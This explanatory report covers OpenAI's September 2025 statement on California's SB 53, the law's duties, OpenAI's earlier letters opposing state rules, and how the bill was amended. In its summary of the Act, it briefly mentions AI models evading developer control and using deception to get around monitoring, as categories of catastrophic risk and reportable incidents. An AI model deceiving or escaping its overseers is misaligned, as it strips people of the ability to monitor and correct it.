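# OpenAI's statement on California's AI safety law SB 53 (September 2025)

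## What OpenAI said, and the law it was responding to

On 29 September 2025 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires companies that build the most advanced AI models, which the industry calls "frontier" models, to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report certain serious incidents to the state. It applies to OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, which had not endorsed the bill. On the day of the signing OpenAI gave reporters a short statement welcoming the law, chiefly as a step towards consistent state and federal rules on AI.

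### The statement

Nolan (2025), in Fortune's *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*, quoted the first part of the statement and paraphrased the rest. OpenAI told news outlets it was glad that the state had created "a critical path toward harmonization" with Washington, and it called harmonization "the most effective approach to AI safety". Nolan's paraphrase adds that the law, if implemented correctly, would enable federal and state governments to cooperate on the deployment of AI. SiliconANGLE's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs landmark AI safety bill into law* (2025), published online on the evening of the signing, has "if implemented correctly" in quotation marks, so the condition was OpenAI's own.

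Neither outlet named the person who spoke for the company. *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, Becker's Hospital Review's summary of a Politico report of 29 September, identifies the spokesperson as Jamie Radice. Lima-Strong's (2025) *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* printed the same words a day later and referred readers to Politico. The quoted phrases match across outlets, so OpenAI probably sent out a single prepared text.

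OpenAI welcomed only the path it said California had created toward harmonization, the company's word for aligning state rules with federal and international ones so that developers do not face duplicate or conflicting duties. Radice did not say whether the duties in SB 53 were good ones.

The statement then claims that alignment between governments is what makes AI safest, but the published wording gives no argument for this. A single set of rules would help developers, since two sets cost more to follow and may contradict each other, but that doesn't show it would make AI safer, because governments can align on lax rules as well as strict ones. In September 2025 there was also very little on the federal side to align with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, counts California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers by law, and observes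 that the federal government had largely declined to act. SiliconANGLE reported that on the day Newsom signed the bill, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had only just proposed a federal bill on evaluating advanced AI systems.

The condition is the vaguest part of the statement, because OpenAI did not explain what correct implementation would involve or which officials would be responsible for it. It seems to mean implementation that lets the two levels of government work together, judging by the words that follow it in Nolan's paraphrase. The condition also left the company room to complain later about how California applied the law, whether or not anyone intended that.

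The published wording contains no endorsement of the bill. Nolan wrote that OpenAI did not endorse it, and Becker's Hospital Review, again relying on Politico, added that the company had not publicly opposed it. Radice named no federal statute, agency or standard, and did not ask Congress to preempt state law, meaning to override it with federal law. Radice did not mention Europe either. In a separate letter in August 2025, OpenAI (2025) had brought up the EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose AI can use to show that they meet the EU AI Act.

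A sharper remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, could also be mistaken for part of the company's reaction to the signing. *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers SB 53 and three other AI bills that Newsom signed within a month, and presents Lehane as an opponent of California's approach. He said America "leads best with clear, nationwide rules" and not with a mixture of state and local ones, gave railroads, aviation and the internet as precedents, and warned that a state-by-state approach causes friction and duplication. The article gives no date or occasion for the remark, and the reports on the signing by Nolan, SiliconANGLE and Lima-Strong do not include it. It therefore shows what a senior OpenAI executive thought about state regulation at some point, but cannot count as part of the company's reaction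 on 29 September. Lehane also treated state rules as an obstacle, whereas Radice treated SB 53 as a way to reach common rules. A company can consistently hold both views if it considers a state law tolerable so long as a national one eventually replaces it, but OpenAI did not say this in its September statement.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 was the second attempt at an AI safety law by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His first, SB 1047, was a broader bill introduced in February 2024. According to Lima-Strong, its first version would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and certify that a model "lacks hazardous capabilities". It would also have subjected developers to outside audits and to liability for how people used their models, according to *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024,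 objecting that a bill aimed only at the most advanced models could give the public "a false sense of security", and asked a group of researchers for recommendations. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener then amended SB 53 to follow their report more closely. According to Nolan, Wiener described the new law as being about transparency rather than liability.

The Act applies to few companies. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Thomas Woodside, a cofounder of the Secure AI Project, which cosponsored the bill, told Nolan that computing on this scale costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a tiny startup can't afford. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.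 Nolan lists OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that have to follow the new rules.

The Act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. Everyday harms such as biased decisions or bad medical advice fall outside the definition unless they reach that scale in one of those ways.

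Each large frontier developer must publish on its website a frontier AI framework, a document that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the framework must describe how the company has incorporated national standards, international standards and best practices agreed on by the industry. It must also cover the company's response to critical safety incidents. Developers choose their own risk thresholds and safeguards, and the Act sets no maximum level of risk for a model. However, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework can face a penalty, so the state can now enforce what used to be voluntary promises.

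Besides the framework, SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an older one, no later than its release. Every frontier developer must describe what the model is for and what it can do. Large developers must also summarize their assessment of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm O'Melveny. In addition, they must report regularly to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) on catastrophic risk from the use of models inside the company. These internal reports are not public. They matter because a developer may use a powerful model for its own research or coding well before it sells access to anyone.

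Reports of critical safety incidents go to Cal OES as well, and here the size of the company makes no difference. A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must notify an authority able to deal with it, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act recognizes four kinds of incident:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, where death or injury results;
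- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category applies before anyone has been harmed. For instance, the theft of a model that nobody has yet misused does not have to be reported under the first category. Cal OES must also set up a channel for members of the public to report possible incidents.

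Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer is keeping to its framework, so the state depends largely on people inside the companies, and SB 53 protects whistleblowers. According to Lima-Strong, the law bars companies from having policies that prevent staff from disclosing information, or retaliating against those who do, when staff have "reasonable cause" to believe that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

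California's Attorney General enforces the Act against large developers, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. One such penalty is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the Act's revenue threshold, and much less for OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, called SB 53 "a step forward", but Nolan reports that he considered the penalties weak even compared with those in the EU's AI Act. He also wanted stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust third-party evaluations, neither of which the law provides.

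Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General revise the Act's definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In the final version, the California Department of Technology recommends updates each year and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. The Act also sets up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research, which has no direct bearing on OpenAI's duties. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), so California had not yet begun to implement it when OpenAI made implementing it "correctly" a condition.

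### Newsom's signing message

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), the letter he sent to the state Senate on the day he signed the law, describes a counterpart to the path that OpenAI welcomed. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for others while no national AI safety standards existed, but wrote that oversight of AI safety "involves joint work with the federal government", especially where national security is at stake. If Congress or the federal government adopted standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", California would have to act again to align the two frameworks, so that businesses did not face "duplicative or conflicting requirements". In his view, SB 53 met this obligation "by authorizing a compliance pathway for critical incident-reporting requirements". A compliance pathway is a rule that lets businesses meet the state's requirements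 by meeting another regime's.

Newsom's wording closely resembles OpenAI's "critical path toward harmonization". He wrote of a pathway and of alignment between policy frameworks, and both he and the company referred to cooperation with Washington. Both also used the word "critical", though Newsom applied it to incidents. The two texts came out on the same day, and nothing in them or in the press reports establishes that either side drew on the other's wording. The trade publication PYMNTS had already used similar language in its report on OpenAI's August letter, writing that the company now seemed to see state governments as "the more immediate path to regulatory harmonization".

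The two differ more in substance. The pathway Newsom described covers only incident reporting, not the published frameworks, transparency reports or whistleblower protections. For any wider alignment, he encouraged the legislature to watch for federal standards and clarify the law if necessary. OpenAI's phrase has no such limit, and someone who read only the company's statement could easily think that all of SB 53 was designed to fit together with federal rules. Newsom also made alignment conditional on federal standards being at least as protective as California's, and said the state would go on "maintaining the high bar established by SB 53". OpenAI's published wording doesn't include that condition, so harmonization with a weaker federal standard would also satisfy it.

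## OpenAI's case for national rules

OpenAI had been asking for national rules on frontier AI for more than a year when Newsom signed SB 53. It made its case most fully in two letters, one opposing SB 1047 in August 2024 and one sent to Newsom in August 2025, while the legislature was considering SB 53. Between the two letters, it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

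### The 2024 letter and SB 1047

On 21 August 2024 OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener to oppose SB 1047, with a copy to Newsom. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, signed the letter. The legislature passed the bill about a week later.

As passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) went well beyond what SB 53 now requires. A developer training a model with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million, would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down completely, and write a protocol for testing it. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. SB 53 has no such ban. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report safety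 incidents to the Attorney General. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the first penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that took $100 million of computing, that is $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53.

Kwon's main argument was about national security. The bill dealt with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He wrote that federal bodies such as the National Security Council, the US AI Safety Institute and the intelligence agencies were best placed to manage these risks, because they had the technical expertise and could handle a crisis or its international consequences. This is a serious point about weapons, because judging whether a model gives an attacker real help requires knowing which information is dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret.

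He added that few people have this expertise, and that if states competed with federal agencies for them, the result would be "a less effective and more fragmented policy". This objection applies most strongly to the bill's nine-member Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved yearly updates to the definition of the models covered. The bill reserved seats on the board for experts in weapons, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, whom federal agencies would presumably also want to hire. The objection is weaker against the duties on developers, because the companies and their auditors would have done most of the testing and checking, and the bill required developers to consider the AI Safety Institute's guidance.

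Kwon's other arguments were economic. A "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, he wrote, while federal policy would help the United States stay ahead of China and lead the development of global standards. He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which the federal government mainly regulates. He also cited Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, who had warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". He predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state. Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom the week before to veto the bill.

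Kwon still saw a role for the states in writing targeted rules on problems like biased hiring and deepfakes, and in helping to build data centers and power plants. He wanted the federal government to handle frontier safety, but was vague about what it would put in the bill's place. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported. By his description, one would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, the third would support AI education, and none would require developers to test a model before releasing it.

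### Wiener's reply and Newsom's veto

Wiener answered the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), writing that the letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this as a sign that OpenAI found the bill's core provisions (safety evaluations before release and the ability to shut a model down) "reasonable and implementable". OpenAI had repeatedly promised to carry out such evaluations.

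Wiener overstated the charge. Kwon objected by name to enforcement by the Attorney General and to the Board of Frontier Models, both provisions of the bill. By then, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), amendments had already removed the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, as Anthropic had suggested. Kwon's objection still applied because he opposed a state having this role at all. But Wiener was right about the duties on developers, since Kwon did not write that the tests, the shutdown requirement or the audits were unworkable or badly designed. This doesn't mean Kwon agreed with them, as he supported only "the intent behind some of its provisions".

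Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally regulate AI, but wrote that it had not acted and that he doubted it would. If California had waited for Congress on data privacy, its residents would have had no protection for their data. His doubts have proved fairly sound. Two years later, in September 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) was still describing dozens of AI bills introduced in the two chambers.

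Wiener also replied to the national security argument, writing that making companies test for catastrophic harm could only strengthen national security. He cited endorsements from Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. This answers a claim that the bill would make the country less safe, but the two endorsements don't settle Kwon's narrower claim that federal agencies would do the work better.

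Wiener called the claim that companies would leave California a "tired argument". The bill covered companies doing business in the state, so moving their headquarters would not have exempted them. This does not address Lofgren's other worry, that a developer might keep a model out of California. Doing so would have meant giving up a very large market, which makes the threat hard to believe for a company like OpenAI, though perhaps less so for a smaller one.

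Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the most advanced models, when smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same focus, so this objection evidently did not stop him from signing it. He also complained that SB 1047 applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system and ignored whether a company was deploying it somewhere risky.

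OpenAI got the veto it wanted, but Newsom did not accept its main reason. He wrote that California did have a role in regulating the technology's "potential national security implications". He added that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, provided that it was based on evidence. So OpenAI knew a year before SB 53 that Newsom might sign a state law on frontier models.

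### Asking Washington to override the states

On 13 March 2025 the company took its case to the new Trump administration. Lehane (2025) sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy proposals whose first heading was "Preemption". Under these proposals, AI companies would work voluntarily with the federal government, for example by letting it test their models on secure premises. In return they would get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on "frontier model security". His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nearly six months earlier. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

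Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a simpler version of the argument to the Senate in May. PBS quoted him as saying it was "very difficult to imagine" how the company could comply with 50 different sets of regulations. He wanted one federal framework with a "light touch".

Congress did not provide national rules. Republicans tried and failed to put a moratorium on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget bill. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) linked that failure to OpenAI's new interest in state governments. The timing fits, but OpenAI did not give this explanation itself.

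### The August 2025 letter to Newsom

Lehane wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, mentions requirements under consideration in California but does not name SB 53. Government Technology, a trade publication, reported it as a warning about the bill, and the blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, read it as an attack on the bill's core.

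Lehane asked California to consider a frontier developer compliant with state requirements if it either signed "a parallel regulatory framework like the CoP", meaning the EU Code of Practice, or entered "a safety-oriented agreement with a relevant US federal government agency". PYMNTS described such companies as "presumptively compliant", which suggests that the state could still show otherwise, but Lehane's wording has no such reservation. Under his wording, signing would also be enough. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), however, a signatory shows that it complies with European law by adhering to the code, not only by signing it. Lehane did not discuss what California should do about a company that signed and then failed to adhere.

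OpenAI could benefit immediately. It announced on 11 July that it would sign the EU code, according to MLex's *OpenAI commits to EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That was a month before the letter, although Lehane wrote "last week". OpenAI also had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the partnership began in 2024 and that the two sides have since renegotiated it.

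Lehane's main reason was duplication. He wrote that the European code already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. OpenAI's announcement about the code, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, listed safety practices the company already had, including a published framework for severe risks, dating from 2023, and the "system cards" that describe the abilities and tested risks of each major model. If a company already publishes this and answers to European regulators for it, preparing separate documents for California could take up its safety staff's time and give the public very little information. The argument's strength depends on how closely the two sets of rules match, but Lehane did not compare any provisions.

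He also returned to Kwon's point about expertise. National frameworks, he wrote, allow reviews that "a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information and national security expertise. He argued that states that care about safety should therefore encourage developers to work with the agencies best equipped for this. Good evidence supports the first half of this argument. In September 2025 NIST (2025), the standards institute that houses CAISI, reported that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to find security issues in their systems, and that both companies had described concrete improvements as a result. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test models in classified environments under newer agreements. California has nothing comparable. Because federal testing is voluntary, a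 state that rewarded companies for agreeing to it might get more models tested.

This supports only the federal half of the request. Lehane credited the European code with the same capacity, but the code is a set of commitments that companies adopt, and signing it does not give anyone access to American secrets. Even on the federal side, a developer can let CAISI test its model for dangerous knowledge without publishing a safety framework or protecting whistleblowers.

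The remaining reasons were about competition. Lehane asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could bear more easily. In a post the next day, OpenAI (2025) wrote, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." This is a good reason to exempt start-ups, but it weakens any complaint about the cost to OpenAI.

Lehane also wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain if inconsistent standards burdened their US rivals. He asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if California's aerospace industry had faced similar burdens. But a Chinese company beyond the reach of California's law may also be beyond the reach of federal law, so the argument supports light, consistent rules, whoever makes them.

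Lehane's last comparison was with the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970 (CEQA), the state's environmental review law. He warned against creating a "CEQA for AI innovation", saying that CEQA had made it much harder to build housing because its wider effects "weren't well understood". Californians of both parties know that complaint, and it is a fair warning that a well-meant law can have unintended harms. That is a reason to draft a state law carefully, but no particular reason to accept a European code in its place.

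The post also warned that some of the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures could create a patchwork of rules. In March Lehane had counted 781 "AI-related" bills. Many of the bills in these totals presumably covered deepfakes, hiring and other matters that Kwon had been happy to leave to the states, so OpenAI was likely to face fewer sets of frontier safety rules than the totals imply.

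### From the letters to the September statement

| | Letter to Wiener, August 2024 | Letter to Newsom, August 2025 | Statement on SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a role for states in frontier safety? | No, only in areas such as hiring bias, deepfakes and infrastructure | Yes, if they recognize federal and international frameworks | Yes, as a path toward harmonization |
| Which regime should lead? | Federal | Federal agreements or the EU code | Federal, by implication |
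| What does OpenAI ask of California? | To drop SB 1047 | To treat developers as compliant if they join either regime | To implement SB 53 "correctly" |

OpenAI consistently wanted the federal government to come first. The exception is the August 2025 letter, which gave a European code the same standing as an agreement with Washington. The post published a day later put the federal agreement first and described global standards as following from American leadership, and the September statement did not mention Europe.

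The company's view of state law changed much more. In 2024 Kwon wanted California to stay out of frontier safety. A year later Lehane accepted that the state would have requirements and asked it to recognize other regimes as a way of meeting them. The practical difference would have been small for OpenAI, which had a federal agreement and was signing the European code, and so would have had few state requirements left to meet. But a developer that refused both would have faced all of the state's requirements under Lehane's approach and none under Kwon's. OpenAI moved further in the same direction in 2026, when Lehane (2026) praised state frontier laws as "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

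## The case for state rules, and how much of OpenAI's request the law granted

In August 2025, Lehane proposed that a European or federal commitment count as compliance with California's rules. Supporters of SB 53 saw this as a way to avoid the bill's requirements. A few weeks later the legislature added a provision recognizing federal standards, but it was far narrower than what he had requested. During those weeks the legislature also removed several of the bill's stronger parts.

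### Objections to the proposal

The groups sponsoring SB 53 based their case on the lack of any binding rule. In a letter printed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the Secure AI Project and its allies wrote that companies were managing catastrophic risks "without any requirement that they inform the public". The large developers had made voluntary safety commitments, and a California State Senate press release described Wiener's bill as a way to turn these into law and "establish a level playing field". Congress had passed nothing equivalent, so California had no federal rules to defer to.

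The blogger nomadsvagabonds accused Lehane of confusing harmonization with "substitution". Governments that harmonize their rules align definitions and cut duplicate paperwork, but each can still enforce its own law. Under substitution, complying with one regime counts as complying with the other, and the second government loses its independent authority. The blogger misquotes Lehane's letter in several places, but the distinction fits the letter. Lehane wrote of "harmonizing state-based AI regulation with emerging global standards", then asked California to treat a developer as compliant once it had signed up to another regime.

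Miles Brundage, the former OpenAI policy researcher, doubted that the company cared much about federal leadership. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published shortly before the final votes, quotes him as writing that OpenAI had "literally never laid out a set of coherent principles" for federal regulation. He suspected that it just wanted to "make the number of bills go down". "Literally never" is an overstatement, since Lehane had sent the White House a set of proposals in March, but those offered voluntary cooperation in return for protection from state law. OpenAI had not proposed a binding federal equivalent of SB 53, so it was hard to tell whether it wanted federal rules or no rules at all.

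OpenAI's best answer is that if Congress's inaction justifies a California law, it also justifies one in every other state. OpenAI argued that California had "a direct stake" in rules that were clear and consistent nationwide. The worry had some basis, since New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, which gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, while SB 53 gave them 15 days. But a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and the two bills required similar safety documents. The risk of inconsistent state laws is a good reason for states to copy one another's laws, but a weaker reason to exempt developers from them.

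nomadsvagabonds objected that the federal agreements companies make with CAISI are voluntary, cover specific tests and focus on national security. The test results need not be public, and California cannot enforce the agreements. A company can also leave one. Lehane's wording required a developer only to "enter into" an agreement, and he did not propose ending the exemption for a developer that left or ignored the testers' findings.

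OpenAI can fairly reply that CAISI can examine things a state cannot, and nomadsvagabonds conceded that California should not run its own tests involving classified biological threats. Federal testing is also stronger than SB 53 on verification. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. California has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, whereas a CAISI test at least has someone outside the company examine the model. However, SB 53 doesn't prevent any developer from working with CAISI, so California did not have to choose between state rules and federal testing.

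The objection to the European half of the proposal is that exempting signatories of the EU Code of Practice would have let a company disclose less to Californians than SB 53 required. According to Transformer, signatories must write safety frameworks and model cards (documents like OpenAI's system cards) but need not publish them in full.

OpenAI could respond that it published such documents voluntarily, and that signatories are still accountable to European regulators under the binding EU AI Act. It could add that publication under SB 53 is also incomplete, because developers may redact trade secrets and other sensitive material. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that the state has no authority to review those redactions. These points are reasonable given how OpenAI behaved in 2025. But a company that publishes voluntarily can stop, and the exemption would also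 have covered every other signatory, however little it published.

### Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz

Anthropic agreed with OpenAI that frontier safety is best handled federally, but it still backed SB 53. Its letter of support appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September. Anthropic wrote that it would ideally have federal rules "instead of a patchwork of state regulations", but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". So the two companies disagreed mainly about what a state should do until there are federal rules.

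Anthropic argued that the bill would formalize practices that it and other leading developers, including OpenAI, already followed. It also argued that without a law, competition might push developers to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" as their models grew more powerful. The second argument is stronger because it applies even if every company is behaving well today. It also explains why a company might want a law that compels it to do what it already does. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since a law based on existing practice would require little change from it and would bind any rival tempted to do less. OpenAI was in much the same position, but according to the San Francisco Public Press, Anthropic was the only covered company that publicly supported the bill.

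Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, disagreed. It had opposed SB 1047, and Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said that SB 53 put start-ups at a disadvantage. He said that states "have an important role in regulating AI", but thought they should target harmful uses, through measures such as consumer protection laws, and "not dictate how technologists build technology". Kwon had made a similar distinction in 2024, leaving matters such as deepfakes to the states.

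McCune's complaint about start-ups is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which covers only frontier developers and reserves its heavier duties for the large ones. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill would miss small developers with dangerous models because it concentrated on large companies. The law also places few requirements on how developers build models, since they choose their own thresholds and safeguards.

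The more plausible worry is that the bill is a first step towards onerous rules. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed even this modest bill for that reason. The bill's text gives them some support. In its findings, the legislature wrote that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". This counts against the bill only if the later rules would be unjustified, and a general warning about first steps doesn't show whether they would be.

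### How the federal clause works

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer meet one state duty by following a federal standard. Subdivisions (h) to (j) of Section 22757.13, which deals with critical safety incidents, set out the procedure.

The process starts with Cal OES, which may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document that meets two conditions. The federal text's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It does not have to require any report to California, so a developer could end up reporting only to a federal agency. The word "may" leaves designation up to Cal OES, so a developer has no right to one even if a suitable federal standard exists.

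Next, a developer that wants to use the designated standard declares this to Cal OES. The state then treats the developer as compliant "with this section", meaning only section 22757.13, to the extent that it meets the federal standard. This lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the designation.

A developer that opts in to a federal standard and then falls short of it violates California's Act. This usefully gives some guidance documents legal force. Companies can normally ignore such documents, but a developer that opts in to one designated by Cal OES must follow it. Opting in can also make the developer's position harder if the federal standard is stricter. If the federal deadline were 72 hours, a developer that opted in and reported after five days would violate California law, even though California's own limit is 15 days. The developer could avoid this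 by not opting in.

Finally, Cal OES must revoke the designation if the federal text stops meeting the conditions, for example if a later administration weakens its guidance below California's level.

This procedure avoids most of what nomadsvagabonds disliked about Lehane's proposal. A developer has to meet the outside standard, not just sign up to it, and California can still act against a large developer that fails to report. But neither route Lehane named qualifies. The EU Code is not federal, and a CAISI agreement is an arrangement with a single company, which is not obviously a law, a regulation or a guidance document. CAISI could publish guidance on incident reporting, which Cal OES could then designate.

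It is unclear whether Cal OES had designated anything by late 2026. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that the clause "may lay the framework for a national standard" on incident reporting, but the federal government would first have to produce a standard that Cal OES can recognize.

### A developer that has signed both

The table compares what California would require of a hypothetical developer under Lehane's proposal, read literally, and under the law Newsom signed. The developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and has trained a frontier model, signed the EU Code of Practice and made an agreement with CAISI.

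| State requirement | Lehane's proposal | SB 53, no federal standard designated | SB 53, developer has opted into a designated standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Treated as met | Owed | Owed |
| Publish transparency reports on new models | Treated as met | Owed | Owed |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risks from internal use | Treated as met | Owed | Owed |
| Protect whistleblowers | Treated as met | Owed | Owed |
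| Report critical safety incidents | Treated as met | Owed | Met by following the federal standard |

If a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured, SB 53 requires it to tell Cal OES within the usual 15 days, while under Lehane's proposal it would not have to report to California at all. If European rules also require a report, the developer has to file both, because the clause recognizes only federal texts. If it has opted into a designated federal standard, it reports as that standard requires.

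The federal clause does not apply to the summaries of internal risk, because the duty to send them is in section 22757.12. It is easy to group them with the incident reports, since both go to the same office.

SB 53 reduces duplication in some other ways that OpenAI could use without waiting for federal action. A developer may put the contents of a transparency report in a system card, which OpenAI was already publishing. This may save the company more work than the federal clause. The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's agreement with OpenAI counts as a contract and forbids the company to disclose a test result, OpenAI would not have to publish that result under the Act, but the rest of the Act would still apply. The Department of Technology must follow federal definitions in its annual recommendations where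 those definitions suit the Act's purposes.

The Act also preempts local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. OpenAI had asked Congress for a similar preemption of state rules.

### What changed between July and September

LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records amendments to the bill on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The San Francisco Public Press judged the July version the strongest. By the 11 September hearing, committee staff had listed a dozen ways the author had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns".

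The bill's largest loss was its requirement for independent audits. From 2030, the July text would have required a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check that it was following its own safety protocol. The auditor would have had access to the relevant internal materials and sent the Attorney General a summary. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an earlier analysis dated 16 July, justified the requirement by noting that teachers do not let students grade their own exams. It acknowledged that AI auditing was immature and had few agreed standards, which is why the duty would not have begun for more than four years. That delay answered the practical objection fairly well, and removing the audits left the gap in verification that ARI later criticized. OpenAI later supported audits.

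The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. In the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a developer that knowingly committed a violation creating a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done so before. A first such violation carried up to $1 million. Less serious violations carried at most $100,000 or $10,000, and a developer that corrected a first minor violation within 30 days would have paid nothing. The final law sets a single maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity, and allows no correction period. It is therefore much more lenient towards the worst repeat offenders, but a company that publishes a document late could in theory face a larger fine than before. The trade groups complained about a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error.

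Several amendments reduced what the state or the public would learn:

- Developers no longer had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, and instead send confidential summaries to Cal OES.
- Theft of a model's weights became reportable only if it led to death or injury.
- A developer no longer had to report the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds.
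- The new whistleblower protections shrank to cover only employees whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, leaving out contractors.

The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. This didn't affect OpenAI, which was well above both figures, but it partly met Lehane's separate request for relief for smaller developers. A frontier developer earning $300 million, for example, now has a light set of duties instead of the full set. Although the final bill is weaker overall than the July version, it covers some companies that the July text would have exempted entirely. A frontier developer earning $50 million now has to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

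The legislature added the federal clause, subdivisions (h) to (j), during the same period. The July text has no equivalent and the text of 5 September contains it, so the legislature added it on 2 or 5 September, about three weeks after Lehane's letter of 11 August. Lehane had asked California to build the European code and CAISI agreements into "any compliance pathway", and Newsom also called the clause a "compliance pathway" in his signing message.

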